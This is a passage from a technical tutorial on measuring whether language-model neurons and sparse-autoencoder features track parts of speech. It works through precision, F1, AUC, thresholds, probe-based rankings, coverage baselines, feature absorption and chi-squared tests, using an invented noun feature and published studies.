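Here $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is 1 for tokens with the label and 0 for the rest, and $\beta$ is the label's base rate. The numerator averages the variance inside the two groups. If a neuron's activation were always 3 on nouns and 0 elsewhere, neither group would have any variance, and the score would be 1. The score would be 0 if the neuron's mean activation were the same on nouns and other words.

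For a yes/no label, this is the squared correlation under another name. The total variance is the variance inside the groups plus the variance between their means, and with two groups the part between the means is $\beta(1-\beta)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2$. The score is therefore

$$\frac{\beta(1-\beta)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

The correlation between $v$ and $y$ is their covariance, $\beta(1-\beta)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, divided by both standard deviations, $\sigma(v)$ and $\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}$. This gives

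$$r=\frac{\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{\sigma(v)}$$

and squaring it gives the same fraction as before. For the invented feature, treated as on or off, $r$ is phi and the score is 0.22², or about 0.05. Knowing which words are nouns explains only 5% of its variance, although three quarters of its firings are on nouns. Squaring also removes the sign, so a neuron that is unusually low on nouns can score as well as one that is unusually high.

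Gurnee and colleagues applied several hundred automatic tests of this kind to neurons in small GPT-2 models. The labels covered spelling, parts of speech, grammatical roles and word forms such as plural. They focused on "universal" neurons, whose activations closely match those of some neuron in other models trained from different random starting points. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in their medium-sized model were universal. Many of these responded selectively to negation, plurals or particular verb forms. These syntax neurons appeared throughout the network, whereas the neurons for single words were mostly in the first two layers.

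These results show that some individual neurons follow grammatical properties. The researchers chose universal neurons because they expected them to be easier to interpret, so the results don't show how common neurons that do this are among the other 97,051.

AUC can also use the size of the activation, since it depends only on which of two tokens has the higher value. Using the size may change the score a lot for a neuron with a different value on almost every token, but it changes almost nothing for a sparse feature. The invented feature fires on both words in only about 0.05% of pairs of a noun and a non-noun, so ranking its firings by size could change its AUC by at most 0.0003.

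### Features that fire on a tenth of all tokens

Most SAE features are rarely active, but some, called dense features, fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. These need special care because a feature that fires often enough will be active on a large share of the tokens in any category, even if it is unrelated to that category.

Suppose a second feature fires at random on 40% of the same text. It hits 6,800 of the 17,000 nouns by luck.

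| Score | Noun feature, 2,000 firings | Random feature, 40,000 firings |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Recall | 0.088 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lift | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Phi | 0.22 | 0 |
| On/off AUC | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The random feature has higher recall than the noun feature and even a higher F1, one of the scores that passed both tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. Lift, phi and AUC all show that the random feature does no better than chance. One way to correct F1 is to compare it with the value that a random unit with the same firing rate would get, $2pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ is the tag's base rate and $q$ is the unit's firing rate. The noun feature's F1 is four times its baseline of 0.04, while the random feature's F1 equals its baseline of 0.24.

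The coverage measure of Bondielli and colleagues has the same problem, because it counts a token as covered if any feature in a group fires on it. Six unrelated features that each fire at random on 40% of tokens would cover about 95% of nouns, verbs and commas, since the chance that none of them fires on a given token is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. To find such overlaps, Bondielli and colleagues calculate how often each tag's group of features fires on words with every other tag.

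Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense features in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They examined SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and counted a feature as dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens. To look for a connection with parts of speech, they recorded which dense features fired on each token of 10,000 sentences (about 200,000 tokens) from the Brown Corpus, an older tagged collection of American English. They merged its tags into broader categories such as noun, verb and article, and calculated an on/off AUC for each pair of feature and category.

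Single categories mostly gave disappointing results. Nouns and proper nouns together predicted some features well, but verbs did less well, as did function words such as articles and prepositions. The researchers then combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one class of "meaningful words", which reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense features in early layers. For an overview chart, they put a feature in this class if its AUC was above 0.75. They don't state in the text how many features passed, but they report brief rises in layers 0 to 4 in the number of features that fire on slightly more than 5% or 10% of tokens, and say these were largely the features related to parts of speech.

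Their AUC runs in the opposite direction from the one in the table of scores. It measures how well the tag predicts the firing, so the formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{a+b}+\frac{d}{c+d}\right)$$

The invented noun feature would score 0.80 by this formula and 0.54 by the other. This formula uses precision in place of recall, so the missed nouns lower the score much less. A paper that reports an AUC for a tag should state what is being predicted.

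If half of all tokens are meaningful words, a feature that fires on 15% of tokens meets the 0.75 cutoff when at least 92.5% of its firings are on meaningful words. That is a real association, since chance would give 50%, but the feature would still miss 72% of the meaningful words.

A narrower feature can also score high for such a broad class. Under the same assumption, a feature that fired on every noun and nothing else would have an AUC of 0.80 for meaningful words. The right way to check for this is to test the narrower categories too, as Sun and colleagues did. In one pair of features from layer 2, one fired on words heavy in meaning and the other on proper nouns and function words. A feature from layer 3 fired selectively on proper nouns. "Meaningful word" is therefore best taken as a rough description of many features, not the exact property each one follows. The tags were also merged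 roughly in places, with interjections included in the noun category.

### Where to set the threshold

Every count so far depends on when a unit counts as firing. For an SAE feature, "above zero" is the natural choice, but many of its activations may be so weak that they have little effect on the model. A higher threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. For the invented noun feature, the figures might look like this:

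| Threshold | Firings | Firings on nouns | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.16 |
| Above 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.053 | 0.10 |
| Above 3 | 200 | 196 | 0.98 | 0.012 | 0.02 |

A researcher could truthfully describe the same feature as 75% or 98% accurate. The 98% figure excludes 1,800 of the feature's 2,000 firings, so a paper that uses a high threshold should report how many firings remain.

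Neurons have no natural threshold of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues count how often a neuron's activation is above zero, but the neurons in their models use a function called GeLU, which can give negative values down to about −0.17. Another common rule is to count only the highest activations, such as the top 1%. Every neuron then fires equally often, which makes comparisons easier, but it also limits recall. If each neuron is allowed 1,000 firings and the text has 17,000 nouns, no neuron can have a recall above 0.06.

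Strongly negative activations cause a bigger problem. For example, Dalvi and colleagues found a verb-tense neuron that is positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense verbs. With a threshold of zero, its recall for the past tense would be close to 0, although its activation clearly distinguishes the past tense. Its correlation with all verbs could also be near 0, because the positive and negative values would partly cancel out. A researcher can avoid both mistakes by scoring positive and negative activations separately, against fine-grained tags. An AUC of 0.1 is as informative as one of 0.9, since it means that the activation is nearly always lower on words with the tag.

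Some SAEs build a threshold into each feature. Sun and colleagues studied SAEs that use JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it passes a level learned in training. When they looked for features that track a token's position in the text, they ignored this threshold and measured how far the model's internal state pointed in the feature's direction, because they suspected that weaker values also carried information. For parts of speech, they used the on/off values. The two methods could give different results for a feature whose activation on nouns often falls just below the threshold.

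### Reading only the strongest activations

Researchers often label a unit by sorting its activations and reading the top ten or twenty examples. For the invented feature, 98% of the activations above 3 are on nouns, so a reader who sampled 20 of them would see only nouns about two times in three. She would then probably call it a pure noun feature. But other words account for a quarter of all its firings and two fifths of those below 1.

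The best-known warning against this practice is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined neurons in BERT's last layer, reading the ten sentences that activated each neuron most strongly in each of four collections of text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia started with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of bags and pockets. Each set seemed to have an obvious meaning, but the meanings were unrelated.

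Other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions, made by mixing many neurons in arbitrary proportions, appeared just as meaningful, with patterns in 27 of 33 sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so their most extreme sentences also come from different regions. Second, similar sentences lie close together in that space, so the top ten tend to resemble one another regardless of what the neuron responds to. Third, people are good at finding patterns, although annotators varied, with one finding 0.56 patterns per set on average and another 1.6.

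Their experiment used one set of activations per sentence, and the misleading patterns were mostly topics and sentence types, so it doesn't measure how often the same mistake happens with parts of speech at single tokens. The advice to test a label on several kinds of text still applies, especially because genres differ so much in their share of nouns.

To check the whole range of activations, they also divided the sentences into five equal groups, from lowest to highest activation, and looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. In any one collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed it in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce. Many of the words involved most often were grammatical, such as *can*, *is*, *are* and *she*. The same method works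 for tags. For example, one can calculate the share of nouns in each fifth of a unit's activations and see whether it rises in fiction as well as in news.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues measured how often their Arabic feature fired on Arabic script at different activation strengths. Of the tokens on which it was barely active, 25% were in Arabic script, compared with 98% for activations above 5. The 25% is nearly 200 times the base rate, so the weak activations were far from random, even though three quarters of them were on other tokens. The researchers argue that strong activations matter most because they have larger effects on the model's predictions. They therefore also weighted each activation by its strength, and found that most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic text. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and their test for Arabic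 script was 0.74.

Later studies routinely checked weaker activations as well. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters examined 30 random features per SAE. For each feature, they read the top 20 examples and a random sample from lower activation ranges, and accepted a label only if it fitted both. The paper warns that the raters may still have been overconfident and missed a second meaning.

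Even a sample from every activation level can't show that a tag is too broad if it includes only tokens on which the unit fires. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* discusses a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word *stop*" fits all its firings and gets a high score, although the feature doesn't fire on most uses of *stop*. Similarly, "noun" would fit every firing of a feature that responds only to plural nouns. The error shows up only if the sample also includes nouns on which the feature doesn't fire.

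In many automated evaluations, one language model now writes a description of the feature, and the same or another model uses it to guess whether the feature fires in new examples. The choice of examples affects the result. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses up to 64 examples with activations above the median and 64 others, so the weaker half of the firings never appears among the positive examples. In the invented case, this would raise the share of nouns among the positives from 75% to 90%.

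Using equal numbers of positive and negative examples also hides the base rate. Suppose an evaluator guesses that the feature fires on every noun. In a balanced sample from the invented text, she would be right on 75% of the examples where it fires and 84% of those where it doesn't, for an average of 80%. Using only the stronger half of the firings would raise the average to 87%. In the full text, she would predict 17,000 firings, and only 1,500 (9%) of them would be real.

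*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more careful design. The model that writes the description receives up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. A second model tests the description on separate articles, with up to 50 firings from all four quarters and 50 random examples where the feature does not fire. A harder test takes the non-firing examples from places where a similar feature fires. For the noun feature, those places would probably include many nouns, and the label "noun" would wrongly predict that the feature fires on each one.

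## Finding the units that go with a tag

The scores so far describe one unit and one tag, but a researcher usually starts with thousands of units and has to find the relevant ones. BERT has 768 neurons in each layer's hidden state, and the SAE that Bondielli and colleagues examined has 131,072 features.

One option is to calculate each unit's F1 score or correlation with the tag and sort the results. This finds units that predict the tag well on their own, but it can miss units that are useful only in combination. Suppose one neuron activates strongly on both nouns and adjectives, and another only on adjectives. Subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's picks out the nouns, even though the second never activates strongly on a noun. Many published searches therefore rank units by how much they contribute to a joint prediction.

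### Ranking by the weights of a probe

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's activations. Dalvi and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives every neuron a weight for each tag $l$ and turns the weighted sums into probabilities:

$$P(l\mid z)=\frac{\exp(\theta_l\cdot z)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(\theta_{l'}\cdot z)}$$

Here $z$ is the list of activations on one word and $\theta_l$ is the list of weights for tag $l$. Training looks for the weights that minimise

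$$-\sum_i \log P(l_i\mid z_i)+\lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is large when the probe gives the correct tags a low probability. The second adds up the absolute weights and pushes many of them towards zero. The third adds up the squared weights, which spreads the weight over neurons that carry the same information. For each tag, the neurons with the largest absolute weights come first in the ranking.

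Ranking neurons for all tags together requires one more step. Dalvi and colleagues collected the neurons that made up a small percentage of each tag's total weight, then gradually raised the percentage, adding the new neurons each time. Antverg and Belinkov noticed that this gives every tag the same number of places in the ranking. If one tag has ten important neurons and another has two, each tag gets five of the first ten places, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. Antverg and Belinkov instead sorted the neurons by their average absolute weight across all tags.

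To check their ranking, Dalvi and colleagues set all but a tenth of the translation model's neurons to zero and ran the trained probe again. It tagged 69.8% of English words correctly with the top-ranked tenth and 15.8% with the lowest-ranked tenth. The gap was much smaller in the retraining test described earlier, because a retrained probe can use whatever information is left.

Weights are an imperfect guide to importance. If two neurons carry the same information but one has activations ten times as large, that neuron needs only a tenth of the weight and may rank far lower. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before training removes this problem.

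Duplicate neurons can also make a ranking by weight misleading. Suppose two neurons are exact copies and their weights in the probe must add up to 2. The squared penalty is 2 if each copy gets a weight of 1 and 4 if one copy gets all the weight, so training splits it evenly. A third neuron with a weight of 1.5 then ranks above both copies, even if the signal they share matters more. The absolute penalty is 2 either way, so it doesn't determine the split. The ranking therefore depends partly on how strong the researcher makes each penalty.

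### Greedy selection with a Gaussian classifier

Another approach is to rank neurons by how much they improve tag prediction. The researcher first picks the neuron that best predicts the tags on its own, then the one that most improves the predictions when added to the first, and so on. The method is called greedy because it never revisits an earlier choice.

Selecting neurons one at a time with an ordinary probe takes too long. As *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) points out, choosing the first of BERT's 768 neurons means training 768 probes, and choosing the second means training 767 more. Choosing the first 50 neurons would require 37,175 probes.

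Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoided this with a classifier that needs training only once. It treats the activations on words with tag $t$ as a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. To get the classifier for a subset $C$ of neurons, one simply deletes the entries for all the others:

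$$P(t\mid h_C)=\frac{p(t)\,\mathcal N(h_C;\mu_{t,C},\Sigma_{t,C})}{\sum_{t'}p(t')\,\mathcal N(h_C;\mu_{t',C},\Sigma_{t',C})}$$

Here $h_C$ holds the activations of the chosen neurons and $p(t)$ is the tag's base rate. The next neuron to add is the one that gives the correct tags the highest probability over all words $n$:

$$j^*=\arg\max_{j\notin C}\ \sum_n \log P\big(t_n\mid h_{n,\,C\cup\{j\}}\big)$$

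*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* suggests, but does not show, that selecting neurons by performance should be more robust than selecting them by weights, which depend on the neurons' variance, their correlations with each other and the penalties.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to grammatical attributes in 36 languages and found that a few neurons were enough to encode most of the attributes reliably. The information was more concentrated in fastText, an older system of word vectors, than in BERT. The greedy method is good at finding a small sufficient set of neurons, but it can miss many others that go with the same tag. For example, once it has chosen one of two identical neurons, the other adds no information, so the method ranks it low.

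The Gaussian classifier also works poorly for neurons whose activations don't follow a bell curve, so these neurons seem uninformative. SAE features are an extreme case because they are zero on most tokens. If a feature never fires on adverbs in the training text, its variance for that tag is zero and the Gaussian formula breaks down. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* proposes a probe trained so that one set of weights works for any combination of neurons, which makes greedy selection computationally practical.

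### Ranking without a probe

Antverg and Belinkov proposed a simpler method, which they call Probeless. For each tag $t$, they compute $q(t)$, the average activation vector of all words with that tag, and then add up the differences between the averages:

$$r=\sum_{t,t'}|q(t)-q(t')|$$

The result is one number per neuron, and the neurons are ranked from highest to lowest. The ranking requires no training, so it takes little more time than calculating the averages.

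For more than two tags, the sum measures how much a neuron varies between tags in general. This may not be what a researcher looking for a noun neuron needs. In this invented example, the last column counts each pair of tags once:

| Neuron | Average on nouns | Average on verbs | Average on determiners | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 |
| B | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 + 5 + 2.5 = 10 |

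Neuron B ranks higher, even though neuron A separates nouns from everything else. With only two labels, "noun" and "other", the method reduces to the difference in means, and neuron A ranks higher if the three tags are equally common (4 against 3.75). The sum also ranks neurons with large activations higher, as any difference in means does, unless the researcher rescales the activations first. Two identical neurons receive identical scores, so duplicates are not a problem here.

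The rankings agree more than they would by chance. Two random selections of 100 neurons out of 768 would share 13 on average, and three such selections would share fewer than two on average. In every case that Antverg and Belinkov tested, the top 100 neurons of all three methods overlapped by more than that. Probeless was the most consistent across languages. In one layer of multilingual BERT, 70 of its top 100 neurons for grammatical number were the same in Spanish and French.

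### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Researchers often test a ranking of neurons by training a probe on the top 10 or 50 and reporting its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov show that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with that of the probe. A powerful probe may do well even with badly chosen neurons, and a weak one may do poorly with the best neurons.

To separate the two, they paired each probe with rankings it hadn't produced. They gave the linear probe and the Gaussian classifier seven rankings each: the three described above, the same three reversed, and a random one. They repeated this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT, covering nine languages, 13 attributes (including part of speech) and three layers.

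In almost half of the combinations, every ranking did better than the random order and every reversed ranking did worse, as one would hope. The rest followed two patterns. In the first, the Gaussian classifier with a random or even a reversed ranking beat the linear probe with its own best ranking once the set of neurons was large enough. In the second, the linear probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the Gaussian classifier with its own ranking. This second pattern occurred where few or none of the informative neurons had bell-shaped activations, and the Gaussian classifier sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common label.

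The rankings carried some useful information, since in most combinations each probe did better with a ranking in its proper order than in reverse, with random order in between. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but its own ranking was better for larger sets. Probeless usually came third, although it did best in most of the experiments that changed multilingual BERT's activations. Results for XLM-R were very similar on the probing tests. Both are mid-sized models from 2018 to 2020, so the exact order of the methods may differ in current systems.

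In most of the part-of-speech combinations, the Gaussian classifier won with poor rankings. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to memorisation. They trained the same probes on a control task that gives each word type a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian classifier was less selective than the linear probe in every combination.

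A probe can predict part of speech well by memorising each word's usual tag, because so many words nearly always have the same one. In the English data of Dalvi and colleagues, a table that gave each word its most frequent tag was right 91.6% of the time. Their probe on the translation model's neurons scored 93.5%, only 1.9 percentage points more. A probe that could identify each word from the neurons would therefore score almost as high, even if no neuron represented a grammatical category.

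Antverg and Belinkov point especially to closed classes, whose few members are easy to memorise. This may be only part of the explanation, because they had already excluded labels with fewer than 100 word types, which removed most function words.

A paper that reports 90% accuracy from its top 50 neurons should also report the same probe's accuracy on 50 random neurons. If that accuracy is 88%, the ranking accounts for only two percentage points.

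### A pipeline for groups of features

Bondielli and colleagues adapt weight-based ranking to sparse features. They ran the sentences of the GUM corpus through Llama-3-8B and recorded the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, after layer 30 of 32. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) then converted each recorded vector into feature activations. On this corpus, 826 of the SAE's features never fired.

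They then trained a separate probe for each of the 17 tags to distinguish words with that tag from all other words. In its standard form, this kind of probe minimises

$$\lVert\beta\rVert_1+C\sum_i w_i\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(\beta\cdot x_i+b)}\big)$$

where $x_i$ holds the feature activations on word $i$, $y_i$ is 1 for words with the tag and −1 for the rest, $\beta$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. The first term is an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero. A smaller $C$ makes the penalty count for more, and Bondielli and colleagues used 0.1. The factors $w_i$ make rare tags count more, so that the words with the tag have as much total influence as all the others. In GUM's training portion, one interjection therefore counts about 94 times as much as a word with another tag.

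To find the most salient features for each tag, they next kept only those with positive weights, which make the tag more likely, and sorted them from largest to smallest weight. Some closed classes had one dominant feature. The top feature for determiners had a weight of about 5.5, compared with 2.2 for verbs and 0.8 for adjectives. These weights have the same scale problem as before, because a feature with larger activations needs a smaller weight to have the same effect.

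They then measured coverage, the share of a tag's words on which at least one of the top $k$ features fires:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_c(k)=\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t\in T_c}\mathbf 1\big[\text{some feature in } L_c^{(k)} \text{ fires on } t\big]$$

Here $T_c$ is the set of words with tag $c$, $L_c^{(k)}$ is the set of the top $k$ features for that tag, and $\mathbf 1[\dots]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The size of a tag's group is the smallest $k$ for which coverage reaches 95%. The table gives some of these sizes, mostly calculated from the percentages in the paper.

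| Tag | Features with a non-zero weight | Features for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| NOUN | 10,043 | 34 |
| VERB | 7,404 | 52 |
| ADJ | 8,877 | 81 |
| ADV | 5,218 | 72 |
| ADP | 6,511 | 16 |
| DET | 2,647 | 11 |
| CCONJ | 645 | 4 |
| X | 916 | 82 |

The two columns measure different things. The noun probe gives a weight to more than 10,000 features, while the noun group contains only the 34 features needed, counting from the top of the list, to reach 95% of nouns. The group's size therefore doesn't show that Llama-3-8B represents nouns with 34 features.

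The group sizes also don't closely follow the number of words in each class. Nouns have by far the most word forms in GUM but need fewer features than adverbs, and the largest group belongs to X, a leftover category with only 331 tokens in the training text. The order also changes with depth. In layer 2, nouns need 12 features and adpositions need 71, which reverses the usual contrast between open and closed classes for this pair.

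### Testing whether the groups are enough

Bondielli and colleagues then trained a single classifier to choose among all 17 tags using only the 498 features in the combined groups. They report an accuracy of 0.89 and a macro-F1 of 0.81. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each tag, so interjections count as much as nouns.

These two figures may be slightly too high. The results for individual tags cover 177,410 tokens in total, exactly the size of GUM's training portion, which suggests that the classifier was scored on words it was trained on. Under cross-validation, which tests on words left out of training, accuracy was 0.87 and macro-F1 0.76. A classifier given all the SAE's features scored 0.88 and 0.78, so the 498 features retain nearly all the information about tags that such a classifier can extract from the SAE. The original activations from layer 30 gave 0.92 and 0.84, which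 suggests that the SAE loses some information about tags.

To check that the choice of features mattered, the researchers replaced some of the 498 with random ones:

| Original features kept | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 0% | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The drop is large, but the comparison may be too easy. Bondielli and colleagues don't say that they matched the random features for how often they fire, and most SAE features fire rarely. Suppose 100 of the 131,072 features fire on a typical token. A random set of 498 would then average only 0.38 active features per token, so all 498 would be inactive on at least 62% of tokens. The classifier would have to give all those tokens the same tag. Always guessing "noun" gives an accuracy of 0.17, not far below 0.24. A stricter test would replace each feature with a random one that fires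 about equally often.

### How much coverage chance can produce

Coverage needs a matched baseline for the same reason. If $k$ features fire independently of each other and of the tag, each on a share $q$ of all tokens, their expected coverage of any tag is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

Sixty features that each fire on a random 5% of tokens would together cover $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%, of the words with any tag. The proper-noun group has 60 features and the adjective group has 81, so both could reach 95% coverage by chance if their features fired this often.

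| Each feature fires on | Unrelated features needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 299 |
| 5% of tokens | 59 |
| 10% of tokens | 29 |

SAE features don't fire independently, so a researcher should build the baseline from the SAE's own features. For each feature in the group, she draws a random feature with a similar firing rate, then calculates the random group's coverage. She repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the random groups cover 40% of adjectives on average and the chosen group covers 95%, only the difference of 55 percentage points needs explaining.

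For their check on overlaps between groups, Bondielli and colleagues turned to the test portion of GUM, which they hadn't used to choose the features. They call the share of words with tag $c$ on which the group for tag $c'$ fires $M_{c,c'}$, and define the distinctiveness of a tag as

$$D(c)=\frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'}M_{c,c'}}$$

The average over all tags was 0.27. If all 17 groups fired equally often, it would be 1/17, or 0.06.

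Dividing a group's firing rate on its own tag by the tag's distinctiveness gives the number of groups that a typical word with that tag activates. The determiner group fires on 97.7% of determiners, and determiners have a distinctiveness of 0.35, so a typical determiner activates about 2.8 groups, its own and about 1.8 others. An interjection, with a distinctiveness of 0.093, activates about ten groups in all. The paper says a score of 1 means that a group fires only on its own tag, but under the formula it means that no other group fires on words with that tag. A tag could therefore have a fairly high score even if its group fired on every word in the corpus.

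The same published figures imply that a group fires on about 95% of words with its own tag and about 18% of words with another tag, averaged with equal weight for each tag. Frequent firing alone therefore can't explain the coverage. On average, the groups are related to their tags but far from exclusive to them.

Short test sentences such as "I see the dog" gave a similar result. Bondielli and colleagues counted each group that fired on a word as a prediction of that group's tag. Recall was 0.94 but precision was only 0.19, so each word received about five predicted tags, usually including the right one. Some of the wrong predictions came from features that fire on the first token of any sentence, and that token is a large part of a sentence this short. The high recall shows that the groups carry over to new sentences, but with such low precision, a group's firing is not enough to tag a word.

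The paper also includes controls for memorised words, and the researchers note that probe weights can't show whether the model uses the features.

### Why a missing verb feature is weak evidence

A researcher may search an SAE for a verb feature and find none with a high F1. The way SAEs learn could explain this in at least two ways, even if the model does have a general representation of verbs.

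Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, in which a larger SAE has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. One verb feature might become separate features for verbs of speech, verbs of motion and so on. Suppose verbs are split evenly among 20 features that never fire on anything else. Each has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.05, so its F1 is 0.095. All 20 look like poor verb features when ranked one at a time, although together they identify verbs perfectly. The group measures above can detect this.

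Feature absorption is harder to notice. Here a verb feature does exist, but it stays silent on certain verbs because more specific features have taken over its role there. The L1 penalty used to train many SAEs encourages this. Suppose the model represents the word *said* as the sum of two directions at right angles, each of length 1: $v$ for "verb" and $s$ for what is specific to *said*. An SAE with room for two features could learn either of these pairs:

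| Features learned | Firings on *said* | L1 penalty on *said* |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ and $s$ | both, with activation 1 | 2 |
| $v$ and $(v+s)/\sqrt2$ | only the second, with activation $\sqrt2$ | 1.41 |

Both pairs reconstruct *said* perfectly and handle other verbs equally well through $v$. Since *said* is always a verb, the SAE never has to represent $s$ without $v$. Training therefore favours the second pair, in which the verb feature doesn't fire on *said*. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations for each token. The incentive is similar, because the combined feature frees one of those activations for another feature.

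Absorption lowers the verb feature's recall without removing any information about verbs. The feature for *said* still adds the verb direction to the reconstruction, and in this example its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the verb feature's. Absorption is most likely to affect frequent words, because giving such a word its own feature reduces the total penalty over the training text the most. In a corpus where a few frequent verbs account for half of all verb tokens, a verb feature that missed only those verbs would have a recall of 0.5.

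The pattern of misses can help distinguish absorption from a weak feature. If the misses are nearly all *said*, *was* and *have*, and each of those words has its own feature, absorption is likely. Misses scattered over hundreds of verbs suggest that the feature tracks something narrower, such as tense or meaning. Training a probe on the model's original activations also helps. If the probe identifies verbs easily, including verbs absent from its training data, then the activations contain the information and the SAE has divided it up differently.

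### The type of SAE can decide the answer

Even without splitting or absorption, some types of SAE may be unable to assign a single feature to a part of speech. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, trace this to the shape of the region in which a feature can fire. In a ReLU SAE, a feature fires when

$$w\cdot x+b>0$$

so a flat boundary divides the activations into a side where it fires and a side where it doesn't. JumpReLU features have flat boundaries too. If the activations for verbs lie in the middle of those for other words, no flat boundary can separate them, and no single feature of these types can fire on all the verbs and nothing else.

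Hindupur and colleagues showed this effect in a small experiment with six synthetic clusters of points in two dimensions, alternately close to the centre and far from it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features isolated an outer cluster perfectly, with an F1 of 1, but never scored above 0.5 on an inner one. The SAEs still reconstructed the points about equally well, so reconstruction error, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, did not reveal that some clusters had no feature that isolated them.

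The researchers also designed an alternative called SpaDE. It gives each feature a reference point $w_i$ and bases the activations on squared distances from these points:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{Sparsemax}(-\lambda d),\qquad d_i=\lVert x-w_i\rVert^2$$

Sparsemax turns the distances into non-negative activations that add up to 1, and the activations for distant points are exactly zero. A feature can therefore fire in a limited region around its reference point, even if other words surround that region.

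They tested this on parts of speech using an artificial language. Its grammar is a set of probabilistic rules that expand a start symbol step by step until only words remain. The sentences follow the English order of subject, verb and object. They trained small two-layer transformers on sentences from this grammar, then trained four types of SAE, each with 256 features, on activations from the middle of the network.

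The parts of speech formed visible clusters in those activations. SpaDE's best features matched them with an F1 of 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored lower, and the sparsity level that gave the highest score differed by part of speech. A TopK SAE activates the same number of features on every token, but the clusters varied in how many dimensions they occupied, so the number of features needed for an accurate reconstruction depended on the part of speech.

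Hindupur and colleagues were testing their own design, SpaDE, but the tuning didn't favour it. They fixed its penalty in advance, based on the experiments with artificial clusters, while they reported the best results from a range of settings for the other three SAEs. The main limitation is that the test was small and simple, since the model had only 128 dimensions and the study covered only categories that exclude each other. It is still unclear whether SpaDE would find equally clean features for English parts of speech in a large model.

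The experiment still changes how to interpret a failed search. Bondielli and colleagues found that tags match groups of features rather than single ones, but they used one SAE per layer of one model, and another type of SAE might divide the same activations differently. Even SAEs of the same type can differ. Hindupur and colleagues cite studies in which two SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points learned very different features. A claim that a model has no adjective feature should therefore name the SAE's type, size and sparsity, and it is much stronger if the search also fails in several different SAEs.

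## Testing an association against chance

A search through thousands of units will turn up some that match a tag by luck. Statistical tests estimate how often luck alone would produce a match as good as the one observed. The usual tests assume that tokens are independent and that the researcher tested only one unit. Studies of neurons and features usually violate both assumptions.

### Chi-squared tests

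The invented noun feature fired on 2,000 of 100,000 tokens, and 1,500 of those 2,000 were nouns. Nouns make up 17% of the text, so about 340 of the firings would fall on nouns if the two had no connection. To get the expected count for any cell of the table, one multiplies its row total by its column total and divides by the number of tokens. The expected counts are in brackets:

| | Noun | Other word |
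|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 1,500 (340) | 500 (1,660) |
| Feature silent | 15,500 (16,660) | 82,500 (81,340) |

The chi-squared test of independence adds up the squared gaps between the observed counts $O$ and the expected counts $E$, dividing each by the expected count:

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

Here the result is 4,866. If there were no association, a two-by-two table would give a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if there were no association, and here it is so small that most software rounds it to zero.

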